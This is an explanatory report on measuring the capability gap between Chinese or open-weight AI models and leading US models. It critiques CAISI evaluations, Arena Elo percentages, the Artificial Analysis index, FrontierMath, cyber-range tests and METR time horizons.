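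CAISI published the other on 17 September. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to Anthropic's article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cited the finding in November. An independent analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and placed GLM-5.3 where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

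### Can an interested party measure the gap?

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and its political superiors have been open about the results they want. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

Officials can also decide whether to publish a result. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. The article also calls US testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic, and CAISI underfunded.

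In response to the charge of bias, CAISI notes that it fixed its benchmark suite before it saw V4's results, which rules out choosing tests because V4 failed them. The suite is still not neutral, because counting cyber attacks and abstract puzzles as a fifth of the total each was a judgment, and by 2026 evaluations had already shown that Chinese models were weak in cyber.

CAISI has, however, published findings that favour the Chinese developers. It found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 only four months behind in cyber, where a US agency would have most reason to play down a rival or to raise an alarm. Barry puts GLM-5.3 further behind than that. The two figures come from different tests of different models, but they give no sign that CAISI exaggerates the American lead in cyber.

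Outsiders cannot repeat two of the three tests that produced most of V4's deficit, because the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks are secret. They can check the third, because the capture-the-flag set is public. A held-out test requires some secrecy, but CAISI could still publish a few retired tasks or let a trusted outside group rerun PortBench.

CAISI's secret test tasks are also more exposed when it tests US models. It downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on servers it controls, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks pass through outside systems only in tests of US models. The tasks could leak that way, though this doesn't show that any company has trained on them.

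CAISI ran the weights itself, so no outside provider could spoil the results with a faulty or altered copy of the model. It used the developers' recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing their published scores, on GPQA-Diamond for V4 and on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test for GLM-5.2. Those tests have short answers, so matching the scores shows that the model runs correctly, but not that it is working at its best on long tasks with tools, where the Chinese models fall furthest behind.

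For the long tasks, CAISI runs nearly every model in the same scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and returns the results to it. CAISI also sets a budget in "weighted tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The weighted total is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 23% of the new tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. The limit for PortBench and the capture-the-flag set is one million.

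CAISI treats the models equally to make their scores comparable. But a model may do better in the scaffold its developer trained it for, and a model that reasons at greater length reaches the token limit sooner. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budgets. Token prices also differ between models, so a buyer could let a cheaper model work longer for the same money.

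The wording of a prompt can change scores by more than the gap between models. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the mathematics tests with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The best US model led in mathematics by two or three percentage points at most. CAISI used the better prompt for these tests, but it has not reported a similar search for the best scaffold on PortBench or the cyber tests.

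The result also depends on how much weight each domain gets. Abstract reasoning contains only ARC-AGI-2, so that one benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 is 20 percentage points if each domain has equal weight, 17 if abstract reasoning is left out, and 14 if each benchmark has equal weight. In science and mathematics alone, the lead is about 4 points. V4 matches Opus 4.6 in science and is slightly ahead in mathematics, so its lag would fall to two months or less if only those two domains counted.

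No choice of weights is correct for every purpose. The eight-month estimate far overstates the lag for a company that wants answers to science questions, but it may be about right for someone who wants an agent to work through a large software project. CAISI could show how much the choice matters by publishing the lag under several sets of weights.

### Is the gap widening?

After the V4 evaluation, The Decoder reported that Chinese models were losing ground according to CAISI, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. The article's evidence was CAISI's chart of the two countries' ratings over time. CAISI itself wrote that the US frontier tends to lead by about eight months, but did not claim that the lead was growing.

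CAISI's figures for the gap in months cannot show that it has widened, because there is no figure for 2025 and the two for 2026 fall from eight months to six. Its test scores show the gap widening in some cases and narrowing in others. The next table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the best publicly available US model over the Chinese model in three of CAISI's evaluations.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
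|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| GPQA | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| SMT 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| PortBench | not used | 34 | 36 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | not used | 39 | 31 |

The US leads in mathematics and science have necessarily shrunk because the US models were approaching 100%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the gap was narrower in May but back to its earlier size in July. PortBench and the capture-the-flag set leave more room for differences, but they cover only two dates, and the gap widened on one and narrowed on the other. Both changes are within the margins of error, and the larger one is measured from an estimated score for V4.

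In its chart, CAISI draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and in July it started both lines with OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. There are few Chinese records to fit, so one unusually good or bad model can tilt the Chinese line. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was smallest just after o1, when DeepSeek released R1. Lines that start near that low point will tend to spread apart even if the gap has been steady since.

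The Decoder's report is still partly right if the gap is measured in points, as on CAISI's chart, rather than in months. The American lead in points on Epoch AI's index grew until May 2026, although the lag in months hardly changed. K3 then reversed part of that growth. CAISI has not given K3 or its successor a general rating, so it is unclear whether the gap on its own chart has also narrowed.

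## Public leaderboards, company results and insiders' estimates

The smallest published gaps come from public rankings, companies' own test results and people in the industry. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed" by March 2026, when the best US model led by 2.7%. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%. These are percentages of different things, and neither expresses the gap as a length of time.

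### Arena and the 2.7% gap

The 2.7% comes from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where people enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns thousands of votes into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

The difference between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model:

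chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Given a 39-point gap, voters would on average choose Opus 4.6 over the ByteDance model in 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, the equivalent figure for o1 was 51%.

The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, 1,464. This division is meaningless because an Elo scale has no true zero. The formula for predicting votes uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. The percentage also makes large leads look small. With a 400-point lead, voters would prefer the leader ten times out of eleven, but the gap would be only 27%.

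Arena's 39-point gap equals about five months of progress, since the best US rating rose by about 7.5 points a month between February 2025 (1,405) and March 2026 (1,503). This estimate is rough because it rests on two dates and Arena's ratings shift as votes come in. But it is close to the leading Chinese models' lag of five to six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in the first half of 2026. Arena's gap seems much smaller than Epoch AI's mainly because it is given in points rather than months.

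Votes also measure voters' preferences rather than the ability to solve hard problems. If both answers are correct, the voter has to choose by style, and a voter who cannot check a difficult answer may choose the wrong one. Both effects tend to bring the ratings closer together. CAISI uses the same 400-point scale for the odds of solving a task, and in May it found a 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Arena's comparison involves different models, but that alone could hardly explain why CAISI's gap is more than ten times as large.

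Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues of how companies can improve their position on Arena without improving their models in general. A company can test several variants privately and publish the one that voters like best, and training on Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. The ratings in the AI Index are corrected for style, but this solves neither problem. It is unclear which country benefits more. In the best-known accusation, critics said the American company Meta had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

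The AI Index adds that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but in the Arena figures it reports, R1 was slightly behind o1. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* notes that Chinese models have reached the top five of the overall ranking but none has taken and held first place.

Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in July 2026. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives it 1,678 points, against 1,634 for Claude Fable 5. That 44-point lead also means a 56% chance of being preferred, so K3 was as far ahead in front-end coding as Opus 4.6 had been overall in March. The March figure is now old, because Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

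### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a weighted average between 0 and 100. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 57 for the model, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56).

Scaling01 derived a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from these scores, based on the ages of two models. Fable 5, the first model clearly ahead of K3, was 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, the last record-holder that K3 beat, was 49 days old. GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old, but it does not affect the result because Fable 5 had already set a higher record. Scaling01's trend lines gave a lag of 2.9 months and would cross in late 2027, when Chinese models would take the lead on this index.

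A score two points lower would have changed the lag considerably. With 55 points, K3 would have matched GPT-5.5 instead of beating Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was already the leading model on 30 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), so the lag would have been at least two and a half months.

The choice of tests also suited K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index in June to give more weight to agentic work. GDPval-AA v2, in which models produce the kinds of files that professionals make, counted for 20%. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, counted for 16%, and simulated banking tasks for 14%. Scientific programming counted for 8%, and the remaining 42% covered factual knowledge, expert-level questions and long documents. Advanced mathematics, where K3 was weak, was tested only within broader benchmarks such as Humanity's Last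 Exam, a set of expert-level questions that counted for 12%.

K3 also improved sharply on the most heavily weighted test, GDPval-AA v2. It scored 1,668 Elo points, up from 1,190 for Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 (1,600) and GPT-5.5 (1,494) but lower than Fable 5 (1,760). Scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That distinction matters for K3, whose estimated lag on the ECI, which includes a benchmark devoted to advanced mathematics, was about four to five months.

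The estimated lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also depends on the measure. Yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI matched the same model with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Yaroslavvb measures each lag from the release of the earliest closed model with the same score. By that method, the lag of record-setting open models on the Artificial Analysis index has ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

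Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index when they become too easy, which can suddenly change the measured gap. The next table shows three pairs of models before and after a revision of the index. The later scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and K3 come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| US and Chinese model | Scores on the older version | Scores on the newer version | US lead, older | US lead, newer |
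|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 | 55 and 43 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 59 and 57 | 47 and 44 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58 and 55 | 58 and 46 | 3 | 12 |

The gap widened each time, though only slightly for K3. A small gap shortly before a revision, when the tests are nearly saturated, is weak evidence that China has caught up.

In the current version, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The averaging can still make a large difference look small. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 15% of the index, and Artificial Analysis divides Elo differences on the test by 2,000 before averaging. A 400-point lead therefore adds only 3 points to the index.

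Artificial Analysis has AI models grade much of this work. On AA-Briefcase, it splits the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This should reduce favouritism towards any one company, but all three companies are American, so it would not correct a bias their models share. The index is also mainly in English, so it will not show any relative advantage Chinese models have in Chinese.

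The US lead on the index has grown since July. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points, about six more than K3's original score, although a small part of the difference came from a change in grading. The gap is now 19 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, assuming minor corrections since October have not changed K3.1 Pro's score. Part of this increase comes from the harder tests. Another possible reason, which scaling01 suggested in July, is that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, which made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

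### Where the 6% and 3% come from

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. The article does not explain what the percentages measure.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) gives the underlying scores in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). They come from LiveBench, a leaderboard that grades models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of either score, which rounds to 3%.

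This calculation is more defensible than the one for Arena, because a score of zero on LiveBench is meaningful. But the same scores can also be compared by failure rate. If they are shares of tasks solved, DeepSeek's model fails 18.9% of the time and Anthropic's 16.6%, so DeepSeek's fails 14% more often. Expressing the gap in months would also require knowing how fast the best LiveBench score had been rising.

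The earlier figure of 6% was for June. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* credits it to Bloomberg Intelligence too, and says the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The article mentions LiveBench but does not give the two scores. The 6% probably came from the same kind of calculation, since it falls between the figures for May and September.

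Stanford's 2.7% and the 3% measure different things, so they don't confirm each other, although China Daily quotes both in the same article. One is a difference in test scores, and the other is a difference in voters' preferences divided by an arbitrary number. The gap was much larger on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, or 21% of the American model's score.

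Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst responsible for the figures, cautioned that such rankings change. DeepSeek's model was sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since been released, so the 3% figure does not describe the gap in December.

### Moonshot's own benchmarks

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the same announcement differently, placing K3 mostly ahead of Opus 4.8 but behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

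A count of wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one and weights every benchmark equally. Of the 35 benchmarks, twelve tested vision, twelve agentic work, eight coding, and three reasoning and knowledge. A model that is good at interpreting images could therefore win about a third of them on the vision tests alone.

Moonshot's results leave out cyber, biology and chemistry, the areas that worry governments most. Scaling01 also found no benchmark of serious mathematics, K3's weak point, or of how efficiently the model reasons.

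The coding results are more convincing. They include ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, two benchmarks with larger projects that scaling01 considers informative. K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code that uses AI chips efficiently. Such code makes experiments with new models faster and cheaper, so K3 was near the frontier in a skill that could help Moonshot build its successor. Scaling01 rejects the idea that China has caught up overall but accepts that K3 was comparable to the leading US models at coding.

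### What insiders have said

People in the industry usually estimate the lag in months without showing how they calculated it. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that K3 had reduced the gap from "the debated 6-9 months to something shorter, say 3-5 months". He noted that K3 ranked high on several leaderboards, but ranks can't be converted into months. Lambert used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues publicly for open models and had visited Moonshot's team. His estimate nevertheless fits K3's lag on the ECI.

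In an earlier issue of Interconnects, written while he was still at Ai2, Lambert doubted that the Artificial Analysis index of the time represented the true frontier, and warned that an average can hide a very different result on a single test. He expected open models to stay close behind in coding, where models can train on public code and a computer can check the answers.

K3 came sooner than some US executives had expected. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had expected a Chinese company to need at least another six months to approach the best US models, and Elon Musk had suggested that it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Both run companies that compete with Moonshot.

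Insiders can have reasons to overstate or understate the gap. A large gap reassures an American company's customers and investors, while a small one can help it argue for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Lambert complains that many participants in the debate have a reason to play down open models, and that developers have a reason to exaggerate their own models' abilities. Readers therefore can't correct for these incentives by simply adding or subtracting a month or two.

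People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same release. DeepSeek presented V4 in April as a rival to the leading closed models. Chris McGuire, writing for the US think tank CFR, took the model as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working.

Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, gave one of the shortest estimates. He told the state newspaper China Daily in October that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. His account probably exaggerates China's progress. The largest lag on the ECI since 2023 was 14 months, and apart from the weeks after R1, the lag has seldom been as short as two to three months.

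Other Chinese experts in the same article were more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His view matches CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, thought China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture. Neither estimated the gap in months, but their views carry some weight because both men admitted weaknesses in a newspaper that was celebrating China's progress.

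### What users value

The best argument for leaderboards is that they measure something close to what people use models for. Arena's voters ask their own questions and judge the answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. Scaling01 concedes that the Artificial Analysis index matches users' experience well. K3's weakness in advanced mathematics may matter to a researcher, but most people who want a web page or a spreadsheet won't notice it.

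Training on published test questions also can't explain all of K3's success. The tasks in AA-Briefcase were fully private, and K3 came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K2.6 had scored 727 points lower than K3. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

Developers' choices also suggest that Chinese models are good enough for much ordinary work. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to 7 October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. Developers choose models partly on price, so these figures don't show which model is most capable. They also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

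The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW in July that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". But in the summer of 2026, no Chinese model was both nearly as good as the best American ones and far cheaper. K3 was nearly as good, but in Artificial Analysis' tests it cost $0.94 per task, only a little less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04, less than a twentieth of GPT-5.5's $0.99, but it was 11 points behind GPT-5.5 on the index.

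## Unpublished tests and long, difficult tasks

Kimi K3 came close to the best US models in web coding and office work, but it did much worse in research mathematics and long simulated cyberattacks. In these fields, the best Chinese models of 2026 have mostly been at least about seven months behind, compared with about five on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The extra lag could arise because the tasks are unfamiliar, hard or long. Developers can train models on an unfamiliar kind of task within months, so a gap caused only by unfamiliarity should close quickly.

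### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run code while it works and must submit a short program that outputs the answer, so a computer can mark it. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4.

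In the first Chinese results on FrontierMath Tier 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one of 48 problems and no other Chinese open-weight model solved any, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six (Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*). In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

In June, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which raised all scores but left the rankings broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). On the corrected version of Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). Kimi K3 scored about 39% in July (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so K3 solved about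 16 and Fable 5 about 36. Fable 5's odds of solving a problem were roughly 11 times K3's.

K3's 39% is not directly comparable with the 31% that GPT-5.2 Pro scored in January, because the January score comes from the version with the errors. scaling01 found that GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, was still ahead of K3, so the lag in mathematics was at least seven months. It is not much longer, despite the difference of 49 percentage points, because the US frontier took only six months to get from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5.

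FrontierMath answers are often a single whole number, whereas research mathematicians mostly have to write proofs. The non-profit First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes its June batch of ten problems, which had come up in mathematicians' own research. In early October, First Proof gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help, and 30 experts then graded the anonymised solutions.

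GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the October problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a program that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on K3 cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old by then. This is consistent with the FrontierMath result.

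The test has only ten problems, so a system that could solve a quarter of such problems would still solve none of them about once in 18 tries. The result also depends on the software around the model, since ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra did alone. Better software might have raised K3's score by a point or two, but it probably would not have closed a gap of seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later in October, and First Proof will not run its next batch until January 2027.

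### Short and long cyber tasks

Cyber tests can separate a task's difficulty from its length. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

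On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading US models released four months earlier. It did so at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for an expert with at least ten years' experience. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

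Both Chinese models were further behind on long tasks than on short ones, but the gap on short tasks didn't clearly change with difficulty. The evidence on difficulty is limited because only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

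The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July, found large gaps on both of its tests. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve the benchmark's most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the US models achieved it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models had completed it in six and seven.

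The step counts probably understate the difference. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at 98.7% of steps would complete the range about 66% of the time, and one that succeeded at 93% would complete it 10% of the time. Those rates are close to the actual ones. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but the example shows how two models can look similar on short tasks and very different on long ones.

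The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited the agencies to a selection of tests, and its overall cyber rating, based on ExploitBench alone, has a wider margin of error than those of other models. The agencies also tested the US models with safeguards off to measure their full ability. The public versions have safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The scores therefore measure the gap between what the two countries can build, which is larger than the gap between the models that an ordinary user can get to do such work.

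### Time horizons

METR, a US non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

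chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

Here k determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the task is as long as the horizon. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, had a horizon of 31 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes. On a two-hour task, the curves give R1-0528 a 29% chance of success and o3 a 44% chance. Horizons can therefore differ threefold while success rates on a given task differ much less.

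In June 2025, METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. The next table shows lags for three DeepSeek models, calculated using the release dates in METR's data and the two rules used earlier for the ECI. Horizons are in minutes.

| Chinese model | Horizon | Last US leader it matched | First US leader ahead of it | Lag since the better model came out | Lag since the matched model came out |
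|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (18) | o1-preview, September 2024 (22) | 3.4 months | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 | o1-preview, September 2024 (22) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), October 2024 (29) | 3.0 months | 4.3 months |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), October 2024 (29) | o1, December 2024 (39) | 5.7 months | 7.2 months |

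By the rule that counts from the better model, R1 was 3.0 months behind on METR's tasks and 1.1 months behind on the ECI. Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. That puts it 6.7 months behind by the same rule, compared with 4.9 months on the ECI. For both models, the lag was about two months longer on METR's tasks.

The two extra months are well within the margin of error. R1-0528's horizon could have been anywhere from 13 minutes, a lag of 11 months, to 64 minutes, a lag of six weeks. The true uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller, because all the models took much the same tasks and share some errors. METR also spent only about one working day getting the best performance out of each Chinese model, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

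*louismegatron's shortform* argues that Chinese models could often match the US leaders on these tasks by trying twice, and still cost less. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 50% chance becomes 75% with two attempts. On this view, Chinese models have the necessary skills but use them less reliably.

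A second attempt is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and the US model could try again too. Repetition also can't help with tasks that a model always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Still, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on The Last Ones, which is consistent with part of the gap being in reliability.

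METR's measurements are no longer much use for comparing the two countries. As of May 2026, METR had added no Chinese model since K2 Thinking, and louismegatron points out that the newer version of its test suite included none. The best US models had also become too good for the tasks, and METR now warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

### When the benchmarks change

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues examined for the research firm SemiAnalysis whether open models fall behind again each time the field moves to new benchmarks. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose benchmarks for each. The first era's benchmarks cover school mathematics, short programming problems and general knowledge. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and its benchmarks cover competition mathematics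 and expert-level questions. The third began with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and its benchmarks cover long coding tasks, web research and other agentic work.

The researchers ran most of the tests themselves, with the software and settings that people used when each model came out. They scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best of the era counted as 100, then averaged each model's scaled scores to get its overall score. They then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of the era.

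In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 17 months after its release. In the second era, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and R1-0528 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

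The gap reopened in 2024. By December, the open model DeepSeek-V3 had almost matched GPT-4o on the tests of the first era, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. But US companies had already begun moving to a new kind of model with o1-preview, released three months earlier, and even R1, released in January 2025, was clearly behind on the newer tests.

A new test won't necessarily show a wider gap. SemiAnalysis chose the start of each era in hindsight, to coincide with a leap by a US company, so some gap at the start was almost guaranteed. The halving is also less regular than it looks. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the third era's tests, and open models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third between the second and third eras. By the time open models match the first leader of an era, US companies have released better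 models, so the catch-up time can shrink while the lag behind the frontier stays the same.

The gap has widened less on tests that are merely unusual than on long or very hard ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch AI's average gap on its general index was four months by its lenient rule and six by its strict one, so the unusual subject may have added as little as one month. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They took about as long on the ECI.

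### Why the gap widens

The simplest explanation is that public test questions leak into training data and Chinese developers are less careful than US ones about keeping them out. That would fit the wider gap that *How far behind are open models?* found on private tests.

K3's results don't fit this explanation well, because they depended more on the type of task than on whether the tasks were private. It came second on AA-Briefcase, the office-work test whose tasks are fully private, and did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

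Leakage could also have raised the US models' scores, but OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems doesn't explain its lead on this test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved only five of those 28, but ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

A developer can also train on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark without ever seeing its questions. Cloutier and colleagues consider this easy to do with public benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to benchmarks in a way that hurt its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and gave no test results to support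 the suspicion.

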